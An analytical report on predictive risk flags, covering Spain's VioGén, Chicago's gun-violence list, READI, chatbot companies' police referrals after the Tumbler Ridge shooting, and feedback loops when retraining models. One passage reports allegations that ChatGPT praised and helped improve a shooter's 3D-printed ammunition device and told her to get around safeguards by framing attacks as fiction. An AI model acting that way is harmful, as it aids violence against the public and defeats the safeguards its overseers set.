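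Researchers could use the ministry's data to better test whether the extra protection reduces violence, at least for women near the cut-off for medium risk. Because VioGén's cut-offs are fixed, they could compare women who scored just below the medium level with women who scored just above it, as others did with Wisconsin's dropout labels.

Outside researchers have rarely had access to the data. From 2018 Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, but the ministry never accepted. The group complains that most studies of VioGén are by people who helped develop it. It eventually audited the system from outside, with a foundation that supports survivors. More than 80% of the women it interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% knew their risk level, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*.

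Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismisses that audit because it didn't use VioGén's data. The missing data does limit the audit, but the ministry could have prevented this by accepting the offer. He also fears that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system and compromise its procedures. Removing names and addresses and binding the auditors to secrecy would remove much of that risk.

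### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the results correctly, and disregard or reverse them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

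The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* therefore considers VioGén likely to be high-risk. Whether VioGén legally counts as AI is less clear. The ministry's rules state that it uses no machine learning and doesn't adjust itself as it runs, but this doesn't rule it out, because the Act also covers systems that don't learn after their release. However, the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and VioGén's fixed sum of weighted answers comes close to that. The best argument for including VioGén is that its weights come from statistics on past cases.

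The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. If the rules cover VioGén, the police probably have longer to comply. Article 111 gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they already use into line, unless a significant design change makes the rules apply sooner.

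Article 14 sets no limit on how often people may agree with a system, so a 95% acceptance rate wouldn't break the law. The ban on lowering a risk level is meant to protect women, but it is harder to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to reverse a result. Officers also need to know what the score leaves out, which is difficult while the ministry keeps the formula secret.

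## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago Police Department used a series of models, built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, to compile the Strategic Subject List of people likely to be involved in a shooting. Unlike VioGén, which scores women Spanish police are meant to protect, the list didn't make clear whether police were meant to protect the people on it. The first version predicted who would become a homicide victim, but officers also used it to look for suspects.

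### What commanders received

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. The first model counted a man's first- and second-degree links to homicide victims. He had a first-degree link if police had arrested him together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if the connection ran through one more person. The model added up these links over five years, giving recent ones more weight, and estimated his risk of becoming a homicide victim relative to other people's. It didn't account for whether he had ever been violent himself.

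Each of the city's 22 police districts was supposed to get the names of the 20 highest-scoring people in its area, plus anyone with the maximum score. Headquarters staff then changed the selection using police intelligence, and on 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list.

The department treated these people as "persons of interest" and told district commanders to act on the names, but gave no specific instructions beyond suggesting existing anti-gang programmes. Commanders were supposed to answer for their efforts at regular performance meetings, but nobody mentioned the list in 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers watched there. Senior officers gave advice in only nine presentations. Some of that advice was to stop arresting people on the list for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer.

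Most commanders chose to increase contact with people on the list. Seven districts sent officers to look for them at home or in other likely places, ten told officers to approach them if they noticed them, and five did some of both. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited people with someone from a non-profit, warned them that they were in danger and offered services. That was the only formal offer of help, and it covered fewer than 5% of the people on the list.

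### No detected fall in shootings, but more arrests

The department refused to randomise who went on the list, so the researchers looked for similar people who had been left off. There were many, partly because districts with a lot of high-risk people couldn't list them all. The researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, weighting it to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrests and past contact with police. They adjusted for the remaining differences in risk scores, but had no record of the intelligence that led headquarters to choose one man over another.

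Over the next year, the researchers detected no reduction in the risk of being shot or killed. They estimated that shootings were about 20% lower among listed people, but the uncertainty ranged from about 60% lower to about 75% higher. The pilot could therefore have protected some people without the study detecting it, though most districts did little that might have protected anyone. Citywide homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the decline had started months earlier.

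Preventing every homicide of a person on the list would have made little difference to the city's total, because only three of the 405 homicide victims that year were listed. Only 0.7% of the people listed were killed, though that was more than 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record.

Police were 2.9 times as likely to arrest listed people for a shooting as similar people who weren't listed. This was the only statistically significant difference among the five measures of gun violence, and it is based on nine arrests in one group and five in the other. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to almost 7.

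The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. This is a simpler explanation for the extra arrests than the possibility that the list led to more shootings. It also fits the data, because the extra police contact didn't explain those arrests. Headquarters may instead have added people whom officers already suspected of violence. Shooting dates were available for only five of the nine arrests, and one of those shootings happened before the list existed.

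Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have helped police find more offenders. But a man could be on it because people he knew had died, which is a good reason to warn him but weak evidence that he had shot anyone. The list didn't distinguish people at risk of being shot from those likely to shoot someone, although the two groups overlap. Police commanders received the list but had almost no services to offer, so looking for suspects was one of the few obvious ways to use it.

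### Later versions of the list

The police replied that the study covered an early version of the model, which had since "evolved greatly", and that the model didn't use race (Morris, 2016, *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago*). By then the department was using version 5. The model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That share is much higher than in the pilot, but it covers a longer period and includes people who weren't killed. It also doesn't address the main criticism of the pilot, that officers didn't know what to do with the names.

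The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5, so it was unknown whether these later versions worked any better in practice.

The later versions made it even harder to tell victims from suspects. They predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. They scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not the arrest was for violence. By July 2018 the department had scores for 399,412 people. Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score, because the department assigned identification numbers only to people it had arrested.

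The scores counted arrests even when a court had dismissed the charges or acquitted the person, so extra police attention could raise a score. The department used high scores to help choose people for visits that offered social services, but people who were visited could face harsher charges if they were later arrested. Commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers included scores in arrest reports.

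Some of the people using the scores misunderstood them. About 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one commander said about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said everyone was. The only training material for commanders described version 3, and two commanders knew of no formal training. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years could still have the same score.

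Every sworn officer could see the scores, and nobody monitored how officers used them. The county sheriff also had access under a formal agreement, and the police sometimes sent scores to prosecutors and the mayor's office. Senior police staff nevertheless told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. The department had never obtained a copy of the model and had no plan to run it without the outside researchers. The inspector general recommended that any successor programme treat arrests and convictions differently and consider whether a score indicates a likely victim, a likely offender or both.

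### Jobs and therapy instead of police visits

While the police list was still running, another Chicago programme, the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago), used police records to estimate a man's chance of being the victim of a violent gun crime, or being arrested for one, within 18 months. Like the later police models, it combined the two risks. But if a man's score was high, outreach workers from community organisations could offer him a job.

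*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) tested the programme in a randomised trial with 2,456 men from five neighbourhoods. The model identified some of the men, outreach workers who knew the area referred others, and the rest came from screening of people leaving jail or prison. Half were offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the automatic thoughts that can turn an argument into a fight. The other half could look for help elsewhere.

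The men from all three sources were in great danger. The comparison group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, 52 times the average rate for Chicago.

Of the men offered a place, 55% started the programme. The share was 78% for men referred by outreach workers, 60% for men leaving custody and 37% for men chosen by the model. Outreach workers couldn't find many of the men the model chose, and some of those they found didn't trust them. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 99 current and former participants, many of whom had deeply distrusted anyone outside their immediate circle before joining.

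The table shows the estimated effects on men who took part. The p-values for the three separate outcomes are adjusted for testing several outcomes.

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Participants referred by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of serious violence (main outcome) | −0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.26) | −0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.03) |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −65% (p = 0.13) | −79% (p = 0.03) |
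| Shooting and homicide victimisations | −12% (p = 0.8) | −43% (p = 0.08) |
| Arrests for other serious violence | +11% (p = 0.7) | Small fall, very uncertain |

The trial therefore found no clear effect on its main outcome. The 65% fall in arrests for shootings and homicides is large, but it amounts to 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants, or about 15 in total. Arrests are also a poor measure of how many shootings people commit, because only 5% of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest in 2016.

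The case for the programme looks stronger when each crime is weighted by its cost to society. By that measure, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant (p = 0.03 for the lower figure), compared with a cost of about $52,000. This estimate depends heavily on a small number of shootings and homicides because each is so costly.

The effects differed significantly between the three sources (p = 0.03), and only the men referred by outreach workers showed a clear benefit. Grewal and colleagues call the reduction in these men's arrests "unequivocal", which is too strong for one subgroup in one trial, even though they had planned the comparison in advance. So few men chosen by a model took part that the estimates for them are very imprecise, and the trial therefore doesn't show that READI fails for that group.

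### What outreach workers knew

The model estimated an average risk of 14% for the men it chose and 9% for the men referred by outreach workers. Yet in the comparison group, the two sets of men went on to have similar rates of gun violence. Among men with similar estimated risks, those referred by outreach workers were usually involved in more gun violence. The outreach workers must have known about dangers that weren't in the police records. They could have heard about a new feud, for example, before anyone was arrested or shot.

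Staff also considered whether a man was ready to take part. In interviews, they described passing over men who were intent on revenge, preferred selling drugs, feared leaving their block or wouldn't attend sober. This probably helps explain why so many of their referrals joined. Being able to find the men must also have helped.

But READI had almost no measurable effect on about three quarters of the men outreach workers referred, who had below-average scores or no score. The gains were among the minority with high scores. High-scoring men chosen by the model alone showed no similar improvement, even though those who joined often worked as many hours.

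The evidence for giving places first to men whom the model scores as high risk and an outreach worker also considers at high risk is only exploratory, because the groups were small. Outreach workers may have found other help for the lower-scoring men in the comparison group, which would hide a benefit from READI. They may also have given better support to the men they already knew, in ways that hours of work don't measure. In that case, it would make more sense to build relationships with the men the model identifies than to exclude them.

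A longer follow-up could show whether the gains lasted. Heller was due to present results covering 40 months at a seminar in December 2025 (CPRC, 2025). The new analysis adds hospital records, so it can measure violence in a way that doesn't depend on whom the police arrest.

### Pasco County and Baltimore

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used its list much more aggressively than Chicago's commanders used theirs in 2013. The office scored people to identify "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and sent deputies to their homes. A separate list covered schoolchildren considered at risk. One D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of certain crimes could put a child in that category, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*. Schools use similar signs to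 decide who needs help.

Deputies looked for minor violations, such as long grass and missing house numbers. Robert Jones, whose son was on the list, told FOX 13 News (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies visited his home hundreds of times in a year, arresting his son 16 times and him six times. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the law firm that represented Jones and three other residents, quotes a deputy's email describing the aim as getting people to "move away or go to prison". A colleague listed as his most significant achievement at work that he had helped get people evicted from 13 addresses.

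When the residents sued in 2021, the sheriff's office denied doing predictive policing. It said its programmes relied on criminal histories and schools' assessments and were "focused on serving our community" (Insurance Journal, 2021). In December 2024, just before the trial, it settled for $105,000. It admitted that the visits had violated the residents' constitutional rights, including their protection against unreasonable searches, and promised never to restart the programme. The admissions concern what deputies did at people's homes, so the settlement doesn't establish that scoring people is in itself unlawful.

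Warning people without harassing them may not be enough to reduce shootings either. *Can Gun Violence be Deterred at Low Cost?* (Aboaba and Chalfin, 2024) reports a randomised trial in New York City of a meeting for high-risk people on parole. Officials told them what punishment they would face for reoffending and offered them community services. Parole violations fell by 15%, but gun violence didn't fall.

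Baltimore has had more encouraging results with a fuller programme that began in its Western police district in January 2022. Staff choose people at weekly police-led meetings, not with a predictive model. A detective, an outreach worker and a community member then typically warn each person and offer services such as housing help and temporary jobs. Police separately pursue people they suspect of shootings. In *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale*, Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026) estimate that shootings and homicides in the district fell by about a third within 18 months compared with similar parts of the city. Total arrests didn't change detectably, although arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81%.

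Unlike Chicago's list, Baltimore's programme separates people staff want to talk to from people police want to arrest. The distinction seems to hold in practice, since people referred for a conversation were no more likely than similar residents to be arrested soon afterwards, while arrests of the police's targets rose about tenfold in the first three months. The study wasn't randomised, and three of its eight authors are paid for supporting the programme. It also can't show how much of the fall in shootings came from the warnings, the services or the arrests.

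## Chatbot users flagged as a danger to themselves or others

Chatbot companies have to decide how to respond to a flag mostly from what the user has typed, and the user may be joking, writing a novel or living in another country. Staff in Baltimore, by contrast, can knock on someone's door before deciding whether that person needs help or arrest. OpenAI's ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a good test for future violence would mostly pick out people who would never hurt anyone. But some users tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and then the company may be the only one with a warning.

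### From a message to a ban, a notice or a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence. Software scans conversations and users' behaviour and flags possible breaches of the company's rules. A trained reviewer reads each flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases are investigated more deeply using set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones.

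| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The user tried to use ChatGPT to plan or carry out violence, or seriously broke other rules | The user |
| Notice to a parent | A teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress or, since July 2026, loses the account over violence | The parent, who can't read the conversations |
| Notice to a trusted contact | An adult who has signed up may be at serious risk of self-harm | A friend, relative or carer, without chat details |
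| Referral | The conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |

OpenAI treats danger to oneself and danger to others differently. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For an adult who seems dangerous to other people, the table lists no response between a ban and a police referral. A ban is the only response that alerts nobody except the user, and while it may stop that person from using ChatGPT, it does not reduce the danger.

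The newest option is Trusted Contact, which began in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects serious talk of self-harm, the user sees a message that OpenAI may notify the contact, with suggestions for how to start a conversation with the contact themselves. A small team then reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that it may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice that self-harm has come up and suggests checking in.

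OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour, but that target covers only the company's part of the process. The friend may still be asleep or not know what to say. Warning the user in advance seems wise because some people will call the friend themselves, although others can use the time to remove the contact. The feature can't reach people who never signed up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. OpenAI cites guidance that social connection protects people against suicide, which is a good reason to try the notices but doesn't show that they work.

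### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

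OpenAI confirmed the main facts sixteen days later in a letter to Canadian ministers. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and that human reviewers had considered banning it and referring it to the police. The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

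Accounts differ on who decided against a referral. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen staff debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to. Mother Jones (2026) attributes the decision to company leaders. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that leaders refused. The allegation, which no court has tested, relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

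The remedy depends on which version is true. If reviewers applied the company's test correctly and the case did not meet it, the test was too strict. If they wanted to call the police and executives stopped them, better criteria might not have helped, and the problem was who made the final decision.

The content of the conversations is also disputed. Lawyers for one of the families allege that OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If so, the software labelled the conversations as planning, but the company then judged that they did not show credible and imminent planning.

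Mother Jones has since published more alarming details from unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it. It also reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

Outsiders should soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The dates of the messages will matter as much as their content, because reviewers in June 2025 can't be blamed for missing something the shooter wrote months later on the second account, though the company may be at fault for not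 noticing that account.

### Whether a call to the police would have helped

The police already knew of Van Rootselaar. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, said soon after the attack that officers had visited the home several times over her mental health. They had also once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. In late September the RCMP was still withholding information about the guns used in the attack, according to Bronskill (2026), *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details*.

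British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but nobody can show that it would have. The warning would have had to reach the right officers, and when OpenAI banned the account, it had not yet set up the direct contacts with Canadian police that it promised ministers after the attack. The officers would then have had to take the messages seriously, find legal grounds to act, and do something that still made a difference eight months later.

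On the other hand, officers who knew about her mental health might have seen the messages as the missing evidence that she was thinking of killing people. They might then have checked whether she could get a gun. By not calling the police, OpenAI gave up a chance of preventing the attack, though how large a chance is unknown.

### The new referral criteria

O'Leary told the ministers that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user may now qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

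That assurance is less informative than it sounds, because any company rewriting its rules after a massacre will make sure they cover the case everyone knows about. OpenAI has not said how many other accounts from June 2025 it would have reported to the police under the same rules, or how many of those users were dangerous.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that outside experts had begun helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that some of the work came before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in place by then, staff could have used them to recheck people the company had already banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention any such check, which would have been a much smaller job than rescanning every user.

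After the changes, OpenAI still says in its April description of the process that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible" risk. Taken literally, "imminent" would exclude an attack eight months away, however credible the threat. Since the company says it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account, its reviewers presumably read the word loosely, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever is on duty.

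*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, and teenagers will get less practical information about weapons. These limits could prevent harm without involving the police. Ending conversations early may also give reviewers less evidence of what a user intends.

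### More than 200 referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company supported this claim with links to just two news stories.

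One story is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put the arrest around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

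The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have put a man in jail for two months over something he would never have done. The arrest shows only that the police also found the messages worrying. The chatbot's replies could help a court decide which is true, for example by showing whether the user was going along with a story that the software had suggested.

OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Other figures would be needed to judge the whole process:

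- the number of conversations the software flagged, and the share that reviewers dismissed
- the number of referrals that police found to be groundless
- what the police did, and whether anyone came to harm as a result
- how many users committed violence after a reviewer had decided not to refer them

The company can easily count the flags and dismissals. It needs the police to report back for the other figures, and for the last one it would have to match its records against crimes. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it made the match only because the killer's name was in the news.

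OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives some counts for the first half of 2026, but none for flags or referrals over violence. The company made 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the American centre that collects them, about 300 times the rate of its police referrals. The two tasks are very different, since software can match a known illegal image, while a person has to judge whether a threat is real. American law also requires companies to report such images, but OpenAI decides for itself when to report a threat.

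OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are meant to cover how well the safeguards work and include anonymised examples, but the main questions will remain open if they only give a bigger total and a few more success stories. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

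### A report from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. In a 2026 Florida case, its monitoring software flagged the conversations of Carli Michelle Heller, who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. An employee read the conversations, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. They arrested Heller, who now faces a felony charge of making a written threat, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

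The company followed the same steps as OpenAI, but it alerted law enforcement. It's unclear whether this prevented an attack. The public account comes largely from the sheriff, whose office was the alleged target, and it doesn't show whether Heller had a gun or had taken any step towards an attack.

The sheriff said Heller admitted using Claude like a "diary". People write in diaries about things they don't intend to do, and they don't expect anyone else to read them. A court may have to decide whether something typed to a chatbot is a threat at all if the writer thought no one would read it. But a company that reads a plan to shoot people at a named place can't tell from the text alone whether the writer is only venting, and if a reviewer wrongly decides that he is, several people may die.

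### Lawmakers and courts in Canada and California

After the shooting, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold at which AI companies must alert the authorities. The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A crisis protocol could mean anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police, so it is unclear whether the bill would create the threshold Eby called for. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out.

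In early December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which changes pass. Most of the debate has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, rather than when a company should call the police. British Columbia separately asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

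A compulsory threshold would raise a legal problem that voluntary reporting mostly avoids. Canada's constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the state, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this protection among the rights the bill affects. A company that reads its customers' messages under its own rules is not the state, but if the law orders it to look for certain messages and hand them to the police, a defendant could argue that it is searching on the state's behalf.

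In California, survivors and bereaved families have brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Altman had apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the shooting involves the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. Weichel quotes the province's reply that OpenAI decided in the United States not to alert the police.

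The December order on the chat logs may matter for privacy, though it didn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. OpenAI had argued that an American law on stored electronic communications required it to keep the logs secret, but the judge found that the company hadn't shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. Users' conversations with ChatGPT may therefore not have the same legal protection as their email.

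### The case for a lower threshold, and against it

Eight people died after OpenAI decided that a user didn't meet its test. A police visit does little harm by comparison, even if most visits are unnecessary. People who plan attacks don't always announce a date, so a test that requires an imminent threat will miss those who are months away from acting, when there is the most time to help them. OpenAI has conceded part of this argument by no longer requiring a stated target, means and timing.

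Some school monitoring alerts ended with a child arrested or involuntarily hospitalized, which undercuts the argument's assumption that a visit does little harm. Adults in a mental health crisis can fare worse when armed officers arrive expecting a killer. The officers won't know the person and may have only a few violent sentences sent by a company in another country.

A lower threshold could also lead users to reveal fewer warning signs. If users learn that a dark remark may bring the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including people with violent or suicidal thoughts who have no intention of acting on them. They would no longer see its suggestions to call a helpline or talk to a friend. People who do intend to attack could switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Nobody knows how many users would react in these ways, and without an estimate neither side can show that its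 preferred threshold would save more lives.

Turning the threshold into a legal duty would also risk over-reporting. If the law penalizes a company for each attack it fails to report but not for false reports, the company will protect itself by reporting almost everything. The police would then have to do the sorting that the company's reviewers used to do to find the few serious cases. A company left to choose for itself may report too little, because its executives may worry about how customers and investors would react to learning how often staff read private conversations.

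Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the referral. The company sets the threshold for referring a user but doesn't control how the police respond, so a reviewer can't know whether a doubtful case will lead to a friendly conversation or a raid. A low threshold would be easier to defend if doubtful cases went first to a mental health crisis team and the police stepped in only when there was evidence of a weapon or a plan. OpenAI could also extend Trusted Contact to violence, so that a user could name someone to be told about threats to others. Before sending an alert, reviewers would have to consider whether that person might also be in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

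## How acting on alerts distorts the next model's training data

When a chatbot company reports a user to the police and no attack follows, the record can't show whether the police prevented an attack or the user was never going to carry one out. If the company trains its next model on such records, the model may learn to rate people who write such messages as harmless. The same feedback loop can arise in any service that acts on a model's flags and then uses the results to judge the model or train the next one. The effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026).

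### Four ways the records change

Acting on an alert can prevent the harm that the model predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. If doctors give fluids in time, the record shows a patient who had all the warning signs and came to no harm, so the model looks less accurate the better the treatment works.

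Scrutiny has the opposite effect, because staff find more problems in people they watch closely. Suppose one person in five has a problem, flagged or not, and staff find 80% of the problems among flagged people but only 40% among the rest. The records then show a problem in 16% of flagged people and 8% of the others, so flagged people seem twice as likely to have one. Scrutiny can also create the recorded harm, as when extra police attention in Chicago led to arrests that raised a person's score.

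Some outcomes become known only for the people staff acted on, or only for those they left alone, such as defendants a judge releases. This is called the selective labels problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them.

The outcome a model learns to predict may be a staff decision. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, learned from clinicians' interventions. If a false alarm leads a doctor to order antibiotics, the order can cause the patient to be recorded as having sepsis. Removing a child from home is also a staff decision, but Allegheny County hides the score from investigators, which makes a high score less likely to cause the removal it predicts.

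These effects can cancel out. If help halves the harm in a group while scrutiny doubles the share of harm that staff record, a retrained model might give the group the same risk as before.

### One group of people, three estimates of their risk

Suppose a model flags 1,000 people and gives each a 30% risk. That is right on average, but 600 of them have a 40% risk and 400 have a 15% risk. The model can't tell the two groups apart, but staff can, perhaps because they have met the people. Staff help the 600 and halve their risk.

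| Data used | People | Number harmed | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if nobody had helped | 1,000 | 240 + 60 = 300 | 30% |
| Everyone, after staff helped the 600 | 1,000 | 120 + 60 = 180 | 18% |
| Only the 400 whom staff didn't help | 400 | 60 | 15% |

If the service flags people whose predicted risk is 20% or above, a model retrained on everyone will predict 18% for the whole group and flag none of them. If staff then stop helping, 300 people will come to harm instead of 180. The next retrained model will predict 30% again, and the flags will return. The swings would probably be smaller in a real service, because services often train on several years of data and staff may help some people without a flag.

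Leaving out the people whom staff helped gives an even lower figure, because staff chose the people in most danger and those they left alone were unusually safe. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses "outcome bias" for the error from including everyone and "selection bias" for the error from including only untreated people.

Acting on alerts distorts the training data more when staff act often and the action works well. The Yale kidney alerts changed care for only 5 to 10 patients in every hundred. Even if each change had halved a patient's risk, a true risk of 20% would have appeared in the data as at least 19%. Wisconsin retrained its dropout model every year, partly on pupils whom earlier versions had scored. If the labels had little effect on those pupils' outcomes, they did not distort the training data much.

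### Retraining in a simulated intensive care unit

The distortion could be much larger if staff followed an effective alert. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Its models predicted death or acute kidney injury. The researchers chose how often clinicians would follow a prediction and how well their response would work, changed the outcomes to match, and measured the effect on the models.

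The researchers simulated three situations. When a hospital used a model that predicted death and then retrained it once, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. When the hospital used a kidney injury model first and then trained a new model to predict death, the new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When it used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The researchers held sensitivity at 90% for these comparisons, so a model with lower specificity raises more false flags while predicting the same share of deaths.

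The kidney injury result means that a hospital acting on one model's alerts can spoil the training data for a model it hasn't built yet. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the link between early signs and death. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* warns that the records of any patient whose care a model influenced may be unsuitable for training other models.

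The simulation shows how bad the problem could get under its assumptions, but it doesn't measure the problem in any actual hospital. The researchers acknowledge that usually nobody knows in advance how often clinicians will follow a model or how much good following it will do.

Never retraining a model is also risky, because patients and treatments change. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical* reports that Covid-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that works everywhere, and they advise developers to simulate their updating plans for each hospital.

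### Accurate models that harm patients

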